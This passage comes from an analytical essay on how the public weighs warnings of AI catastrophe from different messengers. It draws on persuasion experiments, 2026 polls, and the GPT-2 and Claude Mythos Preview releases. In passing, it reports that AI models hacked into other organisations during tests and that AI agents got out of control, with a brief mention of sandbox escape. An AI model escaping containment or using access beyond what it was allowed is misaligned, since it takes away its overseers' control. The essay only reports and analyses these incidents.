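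Some discount for company funding is reasonable, because the doctors saw only a summary, which leaves out a lot, including any other trials of the drug that the company ran and didn't publish. If they had been able to see everything about the trial, the funding shouldn't have mattered, since the same method yields the same evidence whoever pays for it. How large the discount should be is harder to say. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) pointed out that the doctors also knew the study was about funding disclosures, and some may have shown more suspicion than they would in their own practices.

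An AI company that publishes a careful safety test is in a similar position. Whether or not the test finds a danger, better methods should make it more convincing, but people will probably still trust it less because the company's name is on it.

### Trust in the people who control a danger

Some messengers also control the danger they describe, as the operator of a nuclear plant does. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that people lose trust in such messengers much faster than they gain it. He drew on a study in which students rated how 45 invented news events would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad news lowered trust far more than good news raised it. The only good event with a large effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down, so that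 people no longer had to take the managers' word.

Slovic suggested several reasons. Bad events such as accidents are visible and happen at a particular time, while years of safe operation produce no news. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Finally, distrust persists because people avoid those they distrust, so they never see evidence that could restore trust.

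Later tests supported the asymmetry but found that it was less general. Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) found that its size depends on how specific the news is and how dangerous people think the industry is. Comparing a vague good policy with a particular accident is therefore a poor test. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) studied genetically modified food in Britain and found that people interpreted events in line with what they already thought of the technology. So a safety failure may harm a company much more among people who were already suspicious of it than among its admirers.

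How much trust affects perceived danger also depends on what people know. In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich had students rate 25 hazards for risk, benefit, their own knowledge and their trust in the authorities responsible. Students with more trust saw less risk and more benefit in hazards they knew little about, but trust made hardly any difference for hazards they knew well. Very few people know enough to judge whether a future AI system could escape human control, so views of that danger should depend heavily on trust. But the study only measured correlations, and in 2005 Poortinga and Pidgeon argued that disliking a technology can lead people to distrust whoever is in charge of it.

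### Experiments with messages about AI

The nearest AI equivalent of Hovland and Weiss's experiment tested beliefs about AI's effect on the environment, not about extinction. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a 2025 discussion paper from the IZA labour-economics institute in Bonn, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. One group read nothing. The others read that AI helps or harms the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. All five groups then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the group that read nothing averaged 8.5.

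| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 points | −30.4 points |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of the message mattered a great deal, but the messenger made a clear difference to only one of the outcomes they measured, the appeal of AI-enabled fridges.

That isn't good evidence that the messenger's identity is unimportant in a dispute about catastrophe. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on the authority of scientists, and neither messenger had an obvious ulterior motive. Hovland and Weiss, by contrast, compared Oppenheimer with Pravda. A comparable test for AI would need a messenger whom the audience actively distrusts.

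People who read about AI's electricity use also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, although the text covered only energy. They seem to have had an overall opinion of AI that any bad news could lower.

The title "scientist" may lend less credibility in AI than in other fields. National surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that Americans view AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they suspect that AI research is having unintended consequences. When an AI scientist warns of danger, part of the audience holds the speaker partly responsible for it.

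Other experiments left out the messenger and varied only the message. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. This is evidence against a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Throughout, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

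Concern also does not always lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise them. Messages about risks to jobs and to children did best, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The team works for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, and the result was awkward for campaigners who had built their case on extinction. It is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because a headline can make someone more worried about extinction without giving them any idea what to do about it.

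Two smaller studies asked people for a probability before and after a warning. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, showed 500 American and Dutch participants, in ten batches of 50, a news article or video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. One reader discussing the results suggested that a CNN clip had worked well because it featured Stephen Hawking, and another credited a different speaker's polished delivery. The results can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the script, because both differed from clip to clip.

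The other took place at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, argued the book's case for 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

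The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change. People chose from broad bands (40–60%, 60–80% and so on), so the median could only jump by a whole band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer at all. The effect depended on how much they already knew:

| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
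|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This fits Siegrist and Cvetkovich's finding that trust matters most where people know the least, but it fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that newcomers heard arguments they hadn't met before. The 20% of experts who moved down were two people. The audience was also unusual, because its median estimate before Soares spoke was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. That question, however, did not mention unimpeded companies.

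Neither study had a control group that answered the questions twice without hearing a warning. Some participants may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the organisers hoped for. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The results show that people will give a higher estimate just after hearing the case for one, but not how much of the rise was due to the messenger.

None of these AI studies gives the same warning of catastrophe to a company, an academic, an official and a campaigner and compares the results. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. If estimates vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a researcher would need about 565 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two messengers. Four messengers and a control group would require roughly 2,800 people, not many more than Brodeur and colleagues recruited.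 Until such results are available, claims that the public believes academics about AI catastrophe and ignores companies, or the reverse, are extrapolations from studies of drugs, submarines and power stations.

### Polls in the autumn of 2026

Pollsters questioned Americans repeatedly in the weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. Bull (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll on 8 October in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. For comparison, SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans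 Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025.

The share of Americans who fear AI depends heavily on the question:

| What people said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 39% | The Straits Times |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (2025) | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
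| AI is developing too fast | 64% | Bull |
| They are somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Even a small chance of extinction can be very concerning, so the 73% in the last row does not mean that three quarters of Americans expect to die. The Politico poll comes closer to measuring how likely people think extinction is, and 17% of its respondents called the destruction of humanity almost certain. Most people also don't have in mind the machine takeover that the best-known warnings describe. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

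How a poll recruits its respondents also affects its results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that more people were negative about AI than positive in all of them. He left out polls of volunteers who sign up to an online panel. His reason was an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. YouGov's panel is open to volunteers, so the 53% in the table deserves more caution than Quinnipiac's 73%, which comes from calls to random telephone numbers.

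Respondents viewed AI companies no more favourably than AI itself. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, reported that people tended not to expect the companies to manage AI responsibly by themselves. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers.

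This distrust predated September. In August the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted particular technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reports that about 76% did not trust Amodei, who had warned about AI for years, compared with around 70% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose company's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement. Amodei's warnings had evidently not won him much trust, but the poll doesn't show that they reduced it, since respondents may have disliked him for other reasons or barely known who he was.

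### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

People can distrust AI companies and still share the fear that several of them have voiced. One possible reason is that scientists and former employees were giving similar warnings, so people didn't have to take the companies' word for it. Another is that a company that admits danger can seem to be arguing against its own interest, like the criminal who argued for stronger courts.

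A third explanation needs no belief in the warning at all. A listener has to judge a company twice, as a witness to the danger and as the manager of it. If the company seems careless or dishonest, its word counts for less, but the danger in its hands also looks greater. The chance of disaster is roughly

chance that the system is dangerous × chance that the company fails to contain it

The listener in the earlier example raised their estimate of the chance that a system was dangerous from 10% to 14% after a warning from a firm that gains from alarm. Suppose they first thought the firm had a 50% chance of failing to contain a dangerous system, which put the chance of disaster at 10% × 50% = 5%. The warning made them suspect that the firm was hyping its product, and they decided that a firm like that would fail 75% of the time. Their estimate of the chance of disaster rose to 14% × 75% = 10.5%,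 about double. Even if they had dismissed the warning entirely and stayed at 10%, it would have risen to 7.5%, because they now thought worse of the firm.

So a listener can treat a warning as pure salesmanship and still become more afraid. This is a problem for companies that hope frankness about danger will reassure people, and for critics who assume that exposing hype will calm the public.

Survey evidence is consistent with this. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, and people who trusted government more favoured regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, as one would expect if they see a danger and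 don't trust the companies to handle it.

But a general dislike of AI could also produce both answers, as Poortinga and Pidgeon suggested for genetically modified food. The British poll is consistent with either explanation. Among people who use AI every day, 41% had a favourable view of AI companies and 34% an unfavourable one, while 76% of those who never use it had an unfavourable view. Using AI may make people trust the companies that make it, or people who distrust those companies may avoid using it.

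### What a poll taken after a warning can show

It isn't clear that opinion of AI changed much in September 2026, although news reports often put a warning and a poll side by side as if the warning had caused the result. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was the same, the margin for the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4 points, so the rise could be chance. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September.

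The rise in concern over several years is much clearer. Roser reports that Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one (52% to 9%) in 2026. Pew changed the wording slightly between the two surveys, but hardly enough to explain a difference of that size. But Pew collected the 2026 answers in June, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had hacked into other organisations, and before the September warnings.

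Even a large rise in September would not have shown that the warnings caused it. Many Americans had spent the summer reading about AI agents breaking into another company's systems, and others were worried about their jobs or about data centres near their homes. Nor does a flat poll show that a warning had no effect. A warning could raise concern by 5 points in the same month that a popular new medical use of AI lowers it by 5, and the poll would not move.

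Comparing people who heard the warning with people who didn't doesn't solve the problem either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People who follow such news probably differ from the rest in education, politics and how worried they already were, so a gap between the groups could have existed before the warning.

A pollster could get a better answer by showing the warning to a random half of the sample before asking the question, as Hoes and Gilardi did with their headlines. If that isn't possible, the pollster could use a survey already under way when the news breaks to compare people interviewed the day before with people interviewed the day after, provided that nothing else important happens that day and that similar people answer on both days. Either method would measure only the effect of one more warning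 on people who have already heard many. By October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned, 53% of respondents to the Yahoo/YouGov survey already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

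## Warnings from companies that sell the technology

The hype objection has a simple commercial logic. As Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, put it, an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, was writing while OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings. The reasoning behind his joke goes roughly like this:

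1. A company that calls its product dangerous implies that the product is powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay for power.
3. The company knows this and warns accordingly.
4. It would therefore give much the same warning whether or not the danger was real, so the warning carries little information.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three, because a company can have a motive to warn about harmless products and still warn about them less often than about dangerous ones. Serazio himself doesn't argue for the fourth step. He thinks that the risks may be real and that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not".

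### What a company might gain

The most obvious gain for a company that warns about its own technology is sales. If sales are the motive, the company can be expected to emphasize dangers that imply a useful skill. A model that can break into a bank's software can also check that software for security flaws, so a warning about hacking also advertises the model's coding ability. The company can be expected to say much less about dangers that are merely embarrassing, such as chatbots that invent legal cases.

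In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that the company was using fear to steer regulation in its own favour and gain an advantage over its rivals. He also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

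A company could profit from rules it also has to obey if they hurt its competitors more. Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would lose 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would lose half. If the law exempts small companies, though, this advantage disappears, so anyone who accuses a company of seeking rules for this reason has to check which companies a proposed law covers.

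Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, and Amodei publicly rebutted the charge (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks, a venture capitalist, also had an interest in the dispute, because venture capitalists invest in the kind of start-up that such laws would burden.

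Other critics think talk of catastrophe diverts attention from harm that AI is doing now. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that Anthropic's safety policies have always concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected ordinary failures such as chatbot errors. The institute noted that criminals had meanwhile used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for fraud and to steal Mexican government data. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe didn't make people less concerned about immediate harms, which counts against part of this complaint. But the experiments tested the public, and a company could still neglect present harms in its own safety work.

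These accusations are hard to reconcile, because a company that only wants sales should want publicity and light regulation, while one that wants to burden its rivals should want strict regulation. A critic who switches between the two accusations can explain anything the company does, so the company's behavior can't test either one.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the industry's own exaggerations. For example, an advertising company might tell clients that its algorithm can make people buy anything. A critic who warns that the same algorithm can make people vote for anyone has believed the company's sales pitch and is repeating it, even though the warning sounds hostile. Vice's introduction to a podcast with Vinsel listed social media, biogenetics and AI as things that could ruin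 us all, and said this is what "people tell you when they're selling something".

According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has also complained that academics who condemn the harm technology does often go on to study the latest hyped invention. Few people use such an invention yet, so he argues that it can't be doing much harm.

The idea is a useful check on journalists and campaigners, who may be advertising for a company when they think they are resisting it. But it can't show that any particular claim is exaggerated. Repeating a company's claim about how powerful a system is spreads hype only if the system is less powerful than the company said, and finding that out means examining the system.

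### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in fairly coherent prose for a page or more. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI gave researchers a technical paper and a version of the model about 8% of the full size.

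OpenAI acknowledged that it took a few tries to get a good sample and that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water. The company called its decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and noted that other researchers could reproduce the model. The phrase "too dangerous to release", which people now associate with GPT-2, does not appear in the announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* attributed the phrase to media coverage.

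Within days, François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, and others called the announcement fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that withholding the model would hurt students and poorly funded academics but do little to stop malicious people, who could rebuild it from the published paper. Two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, replied that they weren't highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones.

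Others thought the caution was justified. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern remembered searching an earlier dialogue system's output in 2016 for a single plausible sentence. GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns shocked the intern. The intern knew people on the project, but anyone could read the story and compare it with the output of older systems.

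OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with a larger version in May and a version half the size of the full model in August. By then Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, had built an open copy, and some researchers thought this made withholding the model pointless. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), a Cornell University study found that readers took GPT-2's articles for genuine news nearly as often as they did New York Times articles. OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use.

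OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after nine months, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but couldn't be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but nobody had caught them doing it. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked or that there had been little to fear. Because Cohen's copy was available for some of that time, the lack of visible misuse is at least mild evidence for the second explanation.

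GPT-2 is an odd example of a sales campaign, because OpenAI had no product on the market. VentureBeat called OpenAI a nonprofit in February, though MIT Technology Review was calling it a for-profit company by August. Publicity was still valuable to OpenAI, whose announcement invited readers to apply for jobs, and it may well have helped the later search for investors. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI noted that his institute was also holding back the largest versions of a similar model, Grover.

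### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement with others and later helped found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and that Mythos had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

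Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

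On the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, published technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. They explained the faulty code in detail, and OpenBSD's developers had already fixed it. They also acknowledged that a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg would, in their view, be hard to exploit.

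But more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and describing those would have helped attackers. For some, Carlini and colleagues published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document describing the flaw. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. The team promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A hash shows that Anthropic had a document, but not that the flaw is serious.

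According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf objected that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no rates of false positives, which are reported flaws that turn out not to be real. A tool that finds 1,000 real flaws among 1,100 reports is very useful, but one that finds them among 100,000 reports may take developers more time than it saves. Khlaaf also thought that calling the restriction a public service helped Anthropic's "safety first" image while preventing outside experts from checking its claims. Henry Ajder, an AI analyst, disagreed in the same article. He found the claims substantial and didn't see the announcement as "security theatre".

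Khlaaf was largely right about what was missing. Carlini and colleagues said they had found no false positives in FFmpeg, where software can confirm a crash automatically, but they gave no overall false-positive rate. They reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. That figure measures agreement about severity, not how often the reports were false positives, and the contractors saw only bugs that Anthropic had already picked out as the most severe. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile post on the blog flyingpenguin, pointed out that the model's 244-page system card, the formal document about its abilities and safety, had no count of newly discovered flaws.

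Anthropic published better figures on 22 May. It reported that the model had flagged 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, and that reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. Of those 1,752, the reviewers judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and as serious as the model had rated them, so the model's severity ratings were often too high. If the remaining flaws were similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 were both real and serious, which supports the claim of "thousands".

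In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger of flaws nearly five months after the launch. He found that, among flaws rated by both the model and the developers responsible for the software, the model had rated 91.5% high or critical and the developers only 51.3%. The ledger covered about a tenth of the 26,153 flaws that Anthropic said it had found. Developers had fixed 202 flaws, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245.

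Garrity doubted Anthropic's latest claim that 91.4% of assessed findings were real, because withdrawals outnumbered fixes. That comparison is weaker than it looks, since the 245 withdrawals are only 9% of the 2,736 flaws in the ledger, close to the 8.6% that Anthropic's figure implies, and withdrawing a report is quicker than repairing software. About three quarters of the entries were still waiting for a fix, so the final rate could be better or worse. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws when its ledger listed 202, which is more awkward for the company.

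### How large a leap Mythos was

The day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that the testers had switched off a protective feature called sandboxing, that free models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he also took the demonstration as proof that regulation needed attention.

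Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, made a similar case. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, noted that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. He thought a rise of about sixteen points on a security benchmark looked like steady progress. Other measures make the difference look much larger:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
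|---|---|---|
| Score on a security benchmark | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Working attacks built from known Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Programs completely hijacked in a test of open-source software | 0 | 10 |

The first row comes from Newport and the others from Carlini and colleagues. Even on the benchmark, the share of tasks the model failed fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. An attacker needs to both find flaws and turn them into working attacks, and AI had become steadily better at the first and enormously better at the second.

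Marcus's point about sandboxing does weaken the Firefox figure. A sandbox keeps a successful attack on one part of a program from giving control of the whole machine, so an attack that works only without a sandbox is less alarming. Carlini and colleagues also described a browser attack that chained four flaws and escaped the sandbox, but they withheld the details, so outsiders couldn't verify it.

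The comparison with free models was less fair. Stanislav Fort, an AI security expert, showed that eight existing models could spot a flaw that Anthropic had advertised. As a reader pointed out under Newport's essay, Fort's company had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints, and had described the result in its own report as an upper bound on what they could do unaided. Mythos had to search whole programs, which is much harder than finding the flaw in a short piece of code already known to contain one.

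Evidence from outside Anthropic has mostly supported its claim about how much Mythos improved on earlier models. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos unusually capable in its tests. Anthropic chose which results to publicise in its May update, but Firefox's code is public, so other people can inspect the repairs.

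Altman dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". He runs Anthropic's main competitor, which had faced the same accusation over GPT-2, so his remark deserves about as much skepticism as Anthropic's announcement. Some of the loudest alarm came from people who don't sell the technology. Thomas Friedman wrote in the New York Times that superintelligent AI was arriving early, "at least in this area". Anthropic had claimed only that its model could beat most human experts at one kind of work, so Friedman's column looks like criti-hype that went further than the company's own claim.

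About two months after announcing Mythos in April, Anthropic added safeguards and put it on general sale. Marcus scorned the move in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He traced the routine of "Scare, hype, release" back to GPT-2 and the people who built it, and noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April announcement.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

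The planned share offering makes the timing of Amodei's warning look suspicious, but it's hard to say whether it gave him more reason to exaggerate the danger or to play it down. He was telling future investors that his product was frighteningly powerful, which could attract them, but also that he might deliberately develop it more slowly, which could put them off. American companies that offer shares to the public must also disclose serious risks, so a chief executive would have a legal reason to mention the danger whether or not he was worried about it.

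Many of Amodei's proposals would restrain Anthropic only if its competitors agreed. A sincere executive would set that condition because stopping alone could let a less careful company take the lead, but an insincere one would too, expecting the others to refuse. The conditional proposals are therefore weak evidence of his motives. The promise about evaluators is stronger evidence, since Anthropic made it unconditionally and people with access to its systems could contradict its public claims.

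### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the companies can first argue that danger doesn't imply a better product. Drivers may pay for a very fast car, but not if its brakes fail. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests, they were admitting to a fault. Critics can answer that a system clever enough to break out of a test still sounds impressive. That is true, but a business that wants to keep its own data safe may not find that appealing.

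Warnings can also drive people away. They invite regulation, and polls in autumn 2026 found that few people liked the companies giving them. But the general public may not be the most important customer. A bank that buys access to a security model, or a fund that buys shares, may be attracted by the same claims that frighten voters. Marcus's observation about Anthropic's valuation fits this explanation, but investors could equally have responded to evidence that the model worked.

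If warning of catastrophe were simply good marketing, every AI company should do it. Meta's leaders had the same reason as others to make their technology sound powerful, but they did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, possibly because a reputation for safety is worth most to the few companies that build their brand on it. If so, the marketing objection could still apply to those companies, but it would need evidence about each of them.

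Some executives voiced these fears before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. ChatGPT appeared seven years later, so he probably didn't invent the fear to sell it. But he co-founded OpenAI in the same year as the post, and warning of a great danger is a good way to attract talented people and donors. People who think AI will be immensely powerful are also more likely to start AI companies, so sincere belief may be common among founders partly because of who chooses to become one.

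The companies sometimes stopped work, which is the most direct answer to the charge that their warnings are just talk. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, Axios reported, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models and, according to Reuters, shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

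The companies lost time against their rivals during these pauses, so the pauses are better evidence than an interview. But they followed incidents in which AI agents had got out of control, so a company that cared only about lawsuits and nervous customers might also have stopped for a while. A two-week pause is short, about 4% of a year, and outsiders can't easily see whether training has stopped. A cancelled release is easier to verify and probably more expensive. Even so, the company decides when the danger has passed and has no obligation to wait until then.

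### Motive and truth

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. The OpenBSD flaw could crash machines whatever Anthropic hoped to gain by announcing it, and Khlaaf's request for a false-positive rate would have been reasonable even from a competitor. Nearly everyone in these disputes has an interest in the outcome. Altman sells a rival model, Sacks is an investor, and Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws. Dismissing claims for that reason alone would mean dismissing most of the criticism along with the warnings.

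Newport recommends almost entirely discounting what AI companies say until someone can verify it independently. But if software developers had ignored the Mythos announcement until May, they would have had six fewer weeks to repair their systems.

### Tests that outsiders can apply

Outsiders can learn more from what a company publishes, gives up and does than from guesses about its motives, and the best place to start is evidence that others can check. In 2019 OpenAI published a paper and a small model that other people used to reproduce GPT-2 within months, so its claims about the system's abilities had strong support of this kind. Its fears of widespread misuse had much less. Anthropic's first evidence was harder to check, but it described some flaws in full, and later figures confirmed the broad claim while showing that severity ratings had been inflated. This supports what Anthropic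 said about hacking, but gives very little support to a claim about extinction, for which there is no evidence comparable to a repaired flaw.

A company's losses are informative too. OpenAI gave up no sales by withholding GPT-2, because it wasn't selling it. Anthropic did forgo general sales of Mythos for about two months, but it could still hope to sell to some of the world's largest companies, and $100 million in credits can serve as a free trial as well as a donation. On 2 June, it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). If Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone anyway, it gave up even less. It probably made a real but modest sacrifice.

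A company's support for rules that bind itself would be harder to fake. In 2019 OpenAI suggested that governments monitor the effects of AI and that politicians consider penalties for people who misuse it, but neither measure would have restricted OpenAI much. With Mythos, Anthropic proposed working with governments and perhaps creating an independent body for large security projects, but it did not propose a binding limit on its own models. Anthropic's wider record is stronger, if Sacks is right that it did more than anyone to bring about state regulation. A listener would still need to know whether those laws burden Anthropic more than its smaller rivals.

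Conduct is the hardest test to score. OpenAI promised to discuss its GPT-2 decision again within six months and did so, and it released larger versions as it gathered evidence about misuse. A company that was moderately worried but uncertain would behave this way. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to offer models like Mythos widely once it had better safeguards, so Marcus was wrong to treat the general release as a reversal in itself. But on 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, and within weeks it began selling to the public. Either its safeguards improved very quickly or it had overstated the problem. Outsiders could help determine which by trying to defeat the safeguards.

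## Warnings from employees, scientists, campaigners and outside testers

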